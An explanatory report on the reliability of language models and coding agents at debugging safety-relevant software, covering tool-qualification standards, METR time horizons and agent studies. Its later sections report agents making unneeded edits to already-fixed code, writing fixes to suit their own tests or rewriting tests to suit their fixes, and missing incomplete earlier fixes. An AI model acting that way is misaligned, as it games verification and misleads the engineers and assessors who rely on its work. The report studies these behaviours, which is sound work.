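# How reliable general-purpose AI models are at debugging safety-relevant software

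## Debugging, safety assurance and what a language model is asked to do

Debugging means finding out why a program behaves wrongly and correcting it. It starts from a symptom, such as a crash, a wrong number on a display, or a machine that halts for no visible reason. An engineer traces the symptom back to a cause in the code, changes the code, and checks that the change worked and broke nothing else.

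Programmers have long tried to automate debugging. In *Automatic Software Repair*, Monperrus (2018) traces the idea of using a program's own tests to guide its repair to a mid-1990s system for a toy language. Many later tools handled one narrow kind of mistake, such as a wrong condition in an if-statement. Engineers now use general-purpose language models, which learned from very large amounts of text and code and answer requests in ordinary language. These models were not built for one codebase or for debugging in particular. An engineer gives the model a bug report and some source files, and it returns a diagnosis, a changed file, or both.

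Misdiagnosing a bug in most software wastes a few hours, but it can lead to injuries if the software controls a brake or an infusion pump, or to a breach if it protects a network from attackers.

### A motor controller that trips too early

A constructed example, much smaller than anything in a real product, makes the vocabulary easier to pin down. A controller samples the current through an electric motor at regular intervals. The requirement is that it must shut the motor off after three consecutive samples above 40 amperes (A). A single high sample may be noise or a brief load, while three in a row suggest a jammed motor that could overheat. This code runs once per sample, and `over_count` starts at zero:

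```
if (current > 40.0)
    over_count = over_count + 1;
if (over_count >= 3)
    shut_off();
```

The program never resets the counter to zero, so it counts all high samples since power-on, but the requirement is about consecutive high samples. A field log contains the samples 41, 39, 41, 39, 41, and the motor stopped at the fifth sample.

| Sample | Current (A) | High samples in a row | Program's counter |
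|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 41 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 39 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 41 | 1 | 3, shut-off |

The test suite has two tests. One replays the field log and checks that the motor keeps running. This test currently fails. The other feeds in a sustained 60 A and checks for a shut-off at the third sample, and it passes.

### Faults, failures and oracles

The shut-off at the fifth sample is the failure, the wrong behaviour that somebody observes. The missing reset is the fault, the defect in the code that can cause a failure. Monperrus places the error between the two, as an incorrect state inside the running program that nobody has noticed yet. Here the error appears at the second sample, when the counter holds 1 instead of 0, three samples before anything is visible from outside.

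(These words wander. *Error* is the worst of them: *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey, notes that people also use it for a fault, a failure or a mistake. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that the definitions differ between standards too. An engineer who asks a model to "find the error" could fairly get back a line of code, a bad variable value or a description of the symptom.)

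*The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. People observe failures but infer faults, and the inference can be wrong even when it reads well. The paper also describes activation conditions, the circumstances under which a dormant fault starts to corrupt the program's state. The motor controller's fault activates only when a high sample comes before a low one. The 60 A test never meets that condition because the current never drops, so there is nothing to reset. A suite with only that test would therefore keep passing with the fault in place.

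An oracle is anything used to decide whether a program's behaviour is correct, such as a test's expected result, a written specification, or an expert who inspects the output. Monperrus distinguishes bug oracles, which detect the unwanted behaviour, from regression oracles, which check that the repair has introduced no new bug. In the example, the field log is the bug oracle and the 60 A test is the regression oracle. Both tests only sample the requirement, since together they specify the correct behaviour for two input sequences out of an enormous number.

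That thinness matters because researchers usually define the repair problem in terms of tests. In Monperrus's version, the input is a program and a test suite with at least one failing test, and the task is to create a patch (a change to the code) that makes the whole suite pass. Such a patch is called plausible. A correct patch removes the fault and keeps all other required behaviour, including behaviour that no test covers. If the tests are right, every correct patch is plausible, but many plausible patches are not correct. For the motor controller, two quite different changes pass both tests, and only one of them is correct.

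This gap existed before language models. GenProg, an influential repair system, deleted, inserted and replaced pieces of code until the tests passed. Its largest evaluation reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs, but later researchers questioned that result. Prophet, a system that learned from past human changes, correctly repaired 15 of 69 real defects from the same benchmark. Language models can write a far wider range of patches than either system. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* that this flexibility also makes more plausible but wrong patches possible, such as those that suppress a symptom without meeting the intended specification.

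### The stages of the job

Debugging in practice loops back on itself a good deal, but the stages have a natural order:

1. Confirm that there is a fault. The engineer reproduces the failure and checks it against the requirement, since the behaviour may turn out to be what the requirement asks for.
2. Locate it. Fault localisation means naming the place in the program that holds the fault, whether that is a file, a function or a line. A useful diagnosis also traces the path from that place to the failure.
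3. Write a patch.
4. Check the patch. At a minimum this means compiling the program and rerunning the tests. Safety work usually demands more, such as analysis tools or trials on the real hardware.
5. Review and accept it. A person who answers for the software reads the change and the evidence, and decides.

A team that uses a language model must first decide what it will use the model's answer for. Someone must also choose what to show the model, which Lin and colleagues list as a separate step in the typical repair pipeline, between localisation and writing the patch. In the example, this choice could decide the outcome, because a model given the code without the requirement would have nothing to indicate that "three" meant three in a row.

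A model can enter at any stage, with more or less freedom. At one end an engineer pastes a function into a chat window and asks what is wrong with it. At the other end stands the coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit code and run programs over many steps. An agent can replay the field log, watch the counter, try a change and run the tests again before a person sees anything. Lin and colleagues sort these arrangements into four tiers of authority:

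- read-only explanation;
- proposing a patch without running it;
- editing and running code in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from everything else;
- actions that can affect shared code, credentials or deployed systems.

Evidence good enough for read-only explanation, they add, does not suffice for the tier with access to shared systems.

They also describe what is being tested as a tuple, ⟨A, C, M, T, V, B, H⟩: the software artifact and task, the context, the model, its tools and permissions, the validators, the budget for retries, and the human intervention. Two scores are directly comparable only if the evaluators have held these components fixed or analysed how they differ. The claim "model X fixes 80% of bugs" is therefore incomplete, because the same model may well score differently with fewer retries or without the ability to run tests.

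### What makes debugging safety-relevant

Suppose a model reads the field log and attributes the trips to electrical noise in the current sensor. This is a plausible guess, since the readings hover around the limit. The team replaces the sensor, by chance the motor doesn't trip for a month, and someone closes the report even though the fault is still there. If the motor drives a ventilation fan in a tunnel, an unnecessary shut-off is itself a hazard, and the team now believes it has fixed the problem.

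A wrong repair can also add a new hazard. The code here protects the motor, and a change that reduces false trips by making the protection less sensitive could leave a jammed motor drawing current until something burns. Similarly, a security patch may block the attack in the bug report but not a slight variation of it, or it may close the weakness but break a function that people rely on. Lin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to count a success only when a single patch passes both the functional tests and the security checks, because an average of the two scores can hide a catastrophic failure in either.

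Then there is the paperwork, which is more than paperwork. Software assurance is the evidence and argument that software is acceptably safe and secure for its use. In regulated fields the developers commonly have to put that argument to an assessor, someone with the standing to reject it. After a change, the assessor will want to know what was wrong, why the change removes it, and how the team knows that everything else still holds. "The model suggested it and the tests pass" answers none of these. A model can draft a good answer to all of them, but a draft is an argument without evidence until somebody has checked it against the program. (Safety standards also scale the proof they demand of a software tool to the use that the team makes of it.)

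### What current models can do, and what a 50% success rate leaves open

Current models are very good at software work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them. Debugging is close to the core of what the time horizon measures. METR's page explaining the method, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes a typical multi-hour task as iteratively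 debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

To get the number, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

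where p is the chance of success and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half.

A safety engineer can hardly plan around a 50% success rate, so the obvious step is to read the same curve at a higher one. GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have long overtaken, is a convenient example because its 50% and 80% horizons are both public. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post relaying METR's results, gives them as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Those two points imply a slope, β, of about 0.8. Extending the curve to 99% success gives tasks of about half a minute. With the same slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would reach 99% success on tasks of around six minutes.

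These estimates are calculated from a fitted curve, not measured. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because it says this would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could swing the result. The curve's shape is also uncertain for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a linear relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for the models was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. The half-minute and six-minute estimates could therefore both be well off, but the horizon at a demanding success rate is still far shorter than the headline horizon.

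The 50% figure is an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average is therefore a poor guide for a team with one fault to fix, because the team needs to know which kind of task it has.

METR's tasks also suit models better than much safety work does, because they are designed to be self-contained, well specified and scorable by a program. In debugging terms, they come with a dependable oracle, which real work often lacks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data from inside two AI companies and found that, at 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than on Google's.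 The comparison is less exact than the ratios suggest, because Naam derived the benchmark estimates from a general capability index. Another objection is that some of the in-house tasks may have been impossible. Even a much smaller gap would matter to someone working with an ambiguous requirement and only two tests.

A competent engineer would find the motor controller's missing reset in minutes, and a current model given the requirement, the code and the log very probably would too. But the assessor has to judge this particular patch in this controller, and a success rate on other tasks, whether 50% or 99%, isn't enough to do that.

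## Deciding what the model's answer may be used for

How much evidence a team needs for a model's answer depends on how the team will use it. Most uses in debugging fall into three types, which the motor controller can illustrate.

The model's answer, that the counter never resets, can be used as a hypothesis. An engineer replays the field log, sees that `over_count` keeps its value through the 39 A samples, and writes the change. If the answer had been sensor noise, the same replay would have exposed the mistake, because the program mishandles the recorded readings whether or not they are noisy.

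The model can edit the code. If it adds a line that sets the counter to zero after a low sample, the team reviews the new file, runs the full set of tests and tries it on the motor, as it would with a colleague's work.

Or the team can use the model's answer as a verdict. Say the controller has another counter, for overheating, and the team asks the model whether that counter has the same fault. If the model answers no and the team skips the code review it would otherwise have held, no later step will catch a mistake in that answer.

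An answer accepted for one use can end up serving another. Suppose the engineer properly tests the model's hypothesis of a missing reset, confirms it, fixes the fault and closes the report. If nobody looked for a further cause because the model mentioned only one, the team has also relied on an unstated verdict that there were no others. A coding agent can produce dozens of these verdicts, since every file it opens and leaves unchanged implies one. Writing down the intended use before asking the model therefore helps, because people are tempted to rely on a convincing answer for more than they had planned.

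### What the safety standards require of a tool

Standards bodies faced this problem long before language models, with compilers, code generators and static analysers (programs that examine code without running it). Their rules depend on what a wrong output could do to the product and whether anyone would notice the error.

In aviation, section 12.2 of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, determines which tools need qualification, and a companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify them. A qualification counts only towards the certification of one particular airborne system, so nobody can qualify a model in general. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the bodies that publish both documents, explains that a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody independently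 verifies its output. A tool needs no qualification if the team does not use it to show compliance with an objective of the standard. The forum gives compilers as an example of a tool that typically needs no qualification, because projects test the compiled program anyway, even though a compiler could corrupt any line of it.

Where a tool does need qualification, DO-178C sorts it by three criteria:

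- Criterion 1 covers tools that could insert an error into the airborne software, such as a code generator.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that could fail to detect an error, where the team also uses the result to justify dropping some other step.
- Criterion 3 covers tools that could fail to detect an error, where the team claims credit only for the check that the tool performs.

*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) gives a program that checks source code against a coding standard as a typical case for criterion 3. Criterion 2 can require more rigour because DO-178C relies on several verification filters in a row, and the team is asking to remove one.

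A tool's qualification level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5, depends on which criterion applies and how critical the software is. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US aviation regulator's circular recognising these documents, sets out the levels. Criterion 1 gives levels ranging from TQL-1 for the most critical software, level A, to TQL-4 for level D. Criterion 2 gives TQL-4 at levels A and B and TQL-5 at C and D, while criterion 3 always gives TQL-5. TQL-1 requires much more work than TQL-5, with 76 objectives compared with 14, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software.

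A model's verdict would often fall under TQL-5, which treats the tool as a black box and requires no evidence about how it was developed, so undisclosed training data is no obstacle. The harder part is the tool operational requirements, where the user states what the tool must do before showing that it does so. For a coding-standard checker, the requirement might be "report every use of a forbidden function". For a model, the natural requirement is "report any fault in this code", and no finite set of tests comes close to establishing that it does. A team could narrow this to "report every counter that some branch fails to reset", which is testable, but a conventional static analyser may then do the job and would be easier to qualify.

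ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, takes a slightly different approach in part 8, clause 11. As the chipmaker Renesas explains, the 2018 edition derives a tool confidence level (TCL) from two judgements, tool impact and tool error detection. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the safety-related product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Most tools are TI2, according to OneSpin, which sells verification software. Tool error detection ranges from TD1, high confidence that the surrounding process would prevent or catch the tool's error, to TD3, little or no confidence. A tool rated TI1 or TD1 gets TCL1 and, as Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* notes, needs no formal qualification, whereas TCL2 and TCL3 tools do. TCL1 is the least demanding level on this scale, while TQL-1 is the most demanding on the other. A team can therefore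 often avoid qualifying a model by strengthening the checks that follow it.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts offline support tools, which engineers use during development, into three classes. Ibrahim and Durak summarise T1 tools as those that generate no output in the executable code. T2 tools support testing or verification and can miss a fault but cannot create one. T3 tools contribute output to the executable code. The class depends on the tool's function, so later checking does not change it. For T3 tools, the standard calls for evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or, failing that, effective measures to control the faults it could cause.

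None of these standards had language models in view. The following table applies their general criteria, and an assessor could read some cells differently.

| Use of the model's answer | DO-178C with DO-330 | ISO 26262-8, clause 11 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis that an engineer tests | No qualification. The engineer's test supplies the evidence, and the team claims no credit for the answer. | TCL1. A wrong hypothesis could mislead the engineer (TI2), but a proper test would very probably expose it (TD1). | T1. The engineer writes any change, so the model's output does not enter the executable code. |
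| Edit that then goes through full verification | No qualification while the team verifies the edit independently of the model. Otherwise criterion 1 applies, with TQL-1 to TQL-4, because the edit can insert an error. | TI2, because the edit can introduce an error. TCL1 if later checks would very probably catch it (TD1), and TCL2 or TCL3 if they are weaker. | T3, because the edit becomes part of the executable code. Full verification can serve as the measure that controls the model's errors. |
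| Verdict that replaces a verification step | Criterion 3 and TQL-5, because the model can miss an error and nobody repeats the check. Criterion 2 if the team drops other steps as well, with TQL-4 at levels A and B. | TI2, because the model can fail to detect an error. Usually TCL3, because the step that would have caught the miss has gone. | T2. The model can overlook a fault but cannot put one into the code. The team must assess its reliance on the model and mitigate likely errors. |

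For edits, it is important that verification be independent of the tool. If a coding agent changes the counter and also rewrites the 60 A test to suit its change, that test no longer verifies the edit independently. The same is true if a team asks the model whether its own patch is correct and skips a review when it answers yes. The team is then using the model's answer as a verdict and needs to classify it as one.

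The verdict row sets far looser requirements than DO-178C would for an unverified edit, because the remaining filters may still catch a missed fault. This reasoning is weaker if the team uses the same model for several of those filters.

### Provider updates and fixed versions

Qualification applies to a particular tool in a particular configuration. LLVM (2025), the open-source compiler project, published slides listing what a tool definition under ISO 26262 must contain, including intended uses, configuration options, expected behaviour under anomalous conditions, known issues with their workarounds, and version tracking. A compiler team can provide this information, but a team using a hosted language model would struggle with several of the items, and its definition could be out of date after the provider's next update.

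Updates are a problem even for conventional tools. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the program verifier of that name, describes an acute tension between rapid development and DO-330's configuration discipline, because each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need requalification. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) makes the same point about language models and adds that qualification is slow and expensive.

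When a previously qualified tool or its operating environment changes, the FAA's circular calls for a change impact analysis to determine which checks the team must repeat. If a compiler gains a new optimisation, engineers can work out which programs it affects. But retraining a language model can shift its behaviour on any input, and engineers can't tell from the provider's release notes which motor-control diagnoses will change. The team then has little information for deciding which tests it can skip, so it has to repeat its tests.

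Suppose a team gives the model *n* independent pieces of code with known faults, and it misses none. A model with a miss rate of *p* would do this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the miss rate. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) includes this standard bound in a framework for admitting AI work into safety-critical projects. Three hundred trials without a miss therefore support a claim that the miss rate is at most 1%, and a claim of 0.1% takes three thousand. Running the model that many times is easy, but it is hard to find three thousand realistic faults that have trustworthy answers and resemble those in the product. The evidence also applies only to the configuration tested, so the team has to start the count again after an update.

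That evidence continues to apply if the model version stays the same. A team can run a model on its own machines, or use a dated version that the provider promises not to alter. It can then keep the model under configuration control, trace each diagnosis to the model that produced it, and test a newer version before switching.

Even a fixed model can answer the same question differently between runs. Tan points out that forcing identical outputs does not amount to validation, since a model could overlook the missing reset every time. Validation evidence, Tan adds, does not by itself amount to formal qualification. The result also depends on the instructions, the files shown to the model and the tools an agent may call, all of which can change even when the model version is fixed.

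Keeping the same model has a drawback too. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model that a team froze a year ago would have about a tenth of the time horizon of the newest public one. A team could therefore finish qualifying a model when a much better but unqualified one is already available. The team might reasonably use the newer model for hypotheses and fully verified edits, where the standards may require no qualification, but it can't use it for verdicts without new evidence.

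A developer might propose using two models from different providers, because DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative method for qualification. Pothon notes in *Dissimilar tools* that DO-330 does not define what this method achieves, so certification authorities may reach different answers. The method also depends on the tools making different mistakes. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, and the larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers. Two models agreeing that a function contains no fault is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

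### Guidance from regulators and NASA

Aviation regulators have mostly fitted AI into the existing rules. In its roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA proposes using existing aviation safety requirements, treating AI as a tool rather than a human, and assigning responsibility clearly. The FAA's circular on DO-178C describes an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. EASA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European counterpart, keeps its technical content consistent with the circular as far as practicable. An applicant who used a language model for debugging can therefore start from the tool rules in the table.

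A new aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft when Tan wrote in October 2026. It defines a process for developing machine-learning components, such as a neural network that runs on board the aircraft. A model that helps an engineer debug ordinary code on the ground is a different case, so the finished standard may not cover how engineers are allowed to use its answers.

FAA personnel must not cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a determination or decision, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). The rule comes from the FAA's *Generative AI Tools and Services*, an internal notice that governs the agency's own staff and not the companies that apply to it. It still matters to applicants who plan to offer a model's answer as evidence, because the FAA officials they deal with are not allowed to do the same.

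NASA's software engineering handbook is more restrictive. Its topic *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* recommends that projects limit AI to applications that are not safety-critical unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. It also encourages assurance staff to use AI tools to find defects and coverage gaps, provided that they validate the results, which amounts to treating the model's answers as hypotheses.

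An older NASA requirement, *Software Tool Accreditation*, probably covers the other uses. It requires project managers to validate and accredit the tools they need to develop or maintain software, and its examples of tools that directly affect the code include debuggers and code generators. A coding agent is arguably both. Accreditation certifies a tool for a specific purpose, so a project that accredited a model for proposing causes of bugs would have to reassess it before using it to approve code.

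### NASA's review of language models and assurance arguments

After a repair, somebody has to argue that the software is still acceptably safe, and a language model can write that argument in seconds. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA engineers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that models do this well, and found 14 works on the subject. Some proposed using models to generate arguments or parts of them. Others used models to find defeaters (reasons an argument might fail) or to translate arguments into a formal notation.

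Only eight of the works described a study of efficacy, and Graydon and Lehman found serious problems with the methods. Four quizzed models on the notation for safety arguments, but the answers are in manuals available online. Six checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one of these, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider and completely identified more than half of the known ones. The examples came from papers older than the models' training data, so the models may have reproduced memorized text. The examples were also small academic cases that left out much of what real certification involves. Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies had not demonstrated efficacy and that the tools remain "experimental".

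Their review covers early models, and part of its argument is now weaker. They argue that thinking is the hard part of an assurance argument and that nobody can automate it. That was easier to defend before models began to match or beat skilled people on METR's coding tasks. Their objections to the evidence hold up better, because a stronger model does not fix a badly designed study. Their concern about supervision also remains. They note that checking a model's argument is a different task from writing one, and that nobody knows how well people do the checking.

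For debugging, the search for defeaters looks like the safest of these proposals. A model might suggest that the repaired motor controller could still trip early if the counter keeps its value after a restart. An engineer can test that in minutes, so a bad suggestion wastes little time. The risk is that the model finds no defeaters and the team takes this as proof that none exist.

### The case for relying on models more

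The existing process depends on people, who are also fallible. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asks whether AI would do any better, and expects that engineers, who now have to justify using AI, will in future have to justify not using it.

The tool rules offer a precedent for this. Pothon recounts that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automated tools because they can be more reliable than people at certain types of analysis, but it required assurance that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces. By that measure, a model checking the overheating counter would have to miss no more bugs than the review the team proposes to skip.

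Graydon and Lehman also want a comparison with the relevant alternatives, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to, and mostly because data is missing. To replace a code review with the model's verdict, a team would need to know how often the model and its own reviewers miss faults in comparable code, and few teams know this even for their reviewers. The team would also need to compare the kinds of fault each misses, since a model that misses fewer faults overall could still be worse at catching the rare fault that injures someone.

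In *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development*, Kirilenko (2025) responds to the NASA review on behalf of Parasoft, which sells testing tools. He also proposes limiting the model's role. Conventional tools would produce the findings, and a tightly constrained model would only sort and reword them, linking every statement to evidence that engineers can rerun. He offers no measurements to support this proposal. He accepts that a qualified person must sign off the final argument, and he advises teams to rethink the arrangement if saving ten hours of work takes ten hours of oversight.

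A more promising argument for wider use does not require much trust in the model. Tan proposes deciding separately for each unit of work whether AI takes part, what evidence would justify accepting its output, and what happens if that evidence is missing. He tried this on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI-generated program for the geometry entered the analysis only after passing 23 deterministic checks, which it did on the first attempt. Later, some of the calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was not enough evidence that the calculation had settled on a stable value, so those results went to an engineer for judgement instead of counting as passes. Tan tested his own framework on only this one case, and he does not claim that it provides certification or proof of structural safety.

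In debugging, this approach would let a model edit code freely where strong automatic checks exist and only propose hypotheses elsewhere. Its weak point is translating the requirement into a check because, as Tan stresses, a sound checker can only establish what somebody has written down for it. If an engineer formalised the motor controller's requirement as "shut off after three samples above 40 A" and left out "consecutive", the original faulty program would pass the check and the correct repair would fail it.

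## Confirming that there is a fault to fix

Before changing the motor controller, a team needs to know that the current program still misbehaves. The field log may come from a unit running last year's software, and a colleague may have since added the missing reset. Or the log may come from a product variant that is required to count every high sample, so the early shut-off is correct.

Replaying the log on the current version takes minutes. If the motor stops at the fifth sample and the requirement is for it to keep running, the fault is in the code that the team is about to change. If the motor keeps running, the team has no reason yet to edit anything. This second outcome is common. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which duplicates made up as many as 49% of all bug reports, and a duplicate often stays open after the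 bug is fixed. An unneeded edit is also a bigger problem in safety-relevant software than elsewhere, because the team has to review and verify it like any other change, and it may break a working protection.

### Agents tend to write the fix first

Coding agents can reproduce failures, but they often don't do so before editing. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) gave Google's internal repair agent 120 human-reported bugs, with 20 attempts at each. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to deliver a fix and a test that reproduced the bug. When it could choose the order, it edited a test file first in about 25% of the attempts in which it edited anything. When instructed to write the test first, it did so in 79%.

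Having the agent write the test first did not make it better at repair. About 17% of its attempts produced a plausible fix, meaning one that passed the developer's own test, which the agent never saw. The figure was 18% when the agent was free to choose. The agent's test was still useful as evidence that a fix worked. Among the free-choice patches whose test failed on the old code and passed on the new, 44% contained a plausible fix. Some of the increase could arise because easy bugs are easier both to test and to fix, but Cheng and colleagues also found that, among patches for the same bug, those with such a test were more likely to contain a plausible fix.

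More than half of those patches were still wrong. In some, the agent had written the fix to suit its own test, or the test to suit the fix, so somebody has to check that the test fails for the reason given in the report.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the same tendency across several agents. Those that gathered context before editing and put effort into validation succeeded more often. Whether an agent reads or patches first is clear within its first ten steps, so a team could stop a run that starts with a patch.

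### Bug reports about code that is already fixed

Gloaguen and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, built a benchmark called FixedBench to measure what agents do when there is nothing to repair. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects that engineers have checked by hand. For each task, they applied the developers' fix and then gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to abstain, meaning to leave the code alone. The researchers ignored changes to tests, comments and documentation, so an agent could add a test for the fixed bug without penalty.

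The job was also made easier by letting the agent run the program and its tests, and by leaving the fix itself as the newest entry in the version history. Even so, the five models made unnecessary changes to the code in 35% to 65% of cases. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B, which were recent when the results came out in May 2026 but have since been overtaken.

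The wording of the instructions had a large effect. Gloaguen and colleagues tried four versions on two of the models:

| Instruction to the agent | Unneeded edits, Sonnet 4.6 | Unneeded edits, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the codebase to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or report that it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

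With 200 tasks, each figure has a margin of error of up to about seven percentage points. Surprisingly, telling the agent to reproduce the issue (third row) made no difference for Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini clearly worse. The fourth instruction differs from the third mainly by one sentence: "If the issue is not present (anymore), report that and don't make changes." With that sentence, both models still solved about as many tasks with real bugs as before.

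Records of Sonnet 4.6's runs help explain why. Gloaguen and colleagues used another model to label what the agent did in each run, then checked a sample by hand and found the labels were right about 80% of the time. With the bug report alone, the agent reproduced the issue before editing in 42.5% of runs. The third instruction raised this to 70% and the fourth to 81.5%. Under both, the agent recognised in about 80% of runs that the bug was already fixed, but under the third it often edited the code anyway. Among the runs where the agent had only the bug report and made unneeded edits, 87% included a change to something other than the reported issue, and 47% included a change with no effect on what the program does.

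So this model needed both to establish that the bug was gone and to be told that finding nothing to fix counted as success. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because training tasks nearly always require a change, but they did not test this.

More reasoning did not clearly help. GPT-5.4 mini abstained correctly in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, which is well within the margin of error. The main experiment, also at the highest effort, gave 60.5%, so two measurements of the same setting differed by more than the lowest and highest efforts did. Better evidence helped somewhat. When the project already contained a test for the fixed bug, unneeded edits fell to 27% for Sonnet 4.6 and 30% for GPT-5.4 mini. Removing the version history and the ready-made test environment, which is closer to what happens when a team pastes a few files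 into a chat window, raised them to 50% and 47.5%.

Agents edit much more sparingly when there is a real fault. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 successful patches to SWE-bench Verified tasks from 18 newer models, removing each block of changed code in turn and rerunning the tests. On average, the tests still passed without 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch, compared with about 14% for the developers' own patches. On a stricter check that also covered behaviour the tests miss, the agents did slightly worse than the developers, so the two are roughly on a par. The edits in FixedBench therefore look more like a response to a false premise in the request than a general habit of changing too much.

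### Code that somebody has partly fixed

The fourth instruction, which worked best on fixed code, can lead an agent to miss an incomplete fix. Suppose a colleague has already added a reset to the motor controller, but it fires only when the current drops below 39.5 A. Replaying the field log now shows no early shut-off, because the log's low samples are all 39 A, so an agent that follows the instruction reports that the issue is gone. But a load that alternates between 41 A and 39.8 A would still trip the motor.

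Gloaguen and colleagues tested this with 150 tasks in which they had first applied a wrong or incomplete patch from a weaker model. All of the tasks still needed a code change, but when given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of them and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the fourth instruction, these figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. The two models solved 6.0% and 2.9% of the tasks, compared with 27% and 24% when the same code didn't have the bad patch.

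With the fourth instruction, Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 80.5% of cases when the earlier fix was complete and in 81.3% when it was not. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 88.5% and 93.6% of cases, respectively. The comparison is rough, because the partly fixed tasks were a harder selection. But since each agent left the code alone about equally often in both situations, a team that hears "no change needed" from one of them learns very little about whether the earlier fix was complete.

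### Repair rate and damage rate

Teams sometimes ask a model to look through working code and fix whatever it finds, without a bug report. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) studied what happens if someone does this repeatedly and accepts every change. They used 20 programming-competition problems with 40 C++ submissions each, some correct and some not. A model received a program, changed it or declared it free of bugs, and then received the result as its next input. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's hidden tests.

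Two rates describe the process:

α = P(correct after a pass | incorrect before it)

β = P(incorrect after a pass | correct before it)

The repair rate, α, is the chance that one pass turns a wrong program into a right one, and the damage rate, β, is the chance that it turns a right one into a wrong one. Wang-Lin and colleagues measured both rates for two small models and two ways of editing, replacing a single passage per pass and rewriting the whole file. The rates below come from runs in which the model always chose its most likely output, and the last column is calculated from them.

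| Model and way of editing | Submission at the start | α | β | α/(α+β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, single passage | correct | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, single passage | incorrect | 0.023 | 0.261 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | correct | 0.040 | 0.165 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | incorrect | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, single passage | correct | 0.041 | 0.424 | 9% |
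| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, single passage | incorrect | 0.004 | 0.440 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whole file | correct | 0.016 | 0.099 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whole file | incorrect | 0.019 | 0.063 | 23% |

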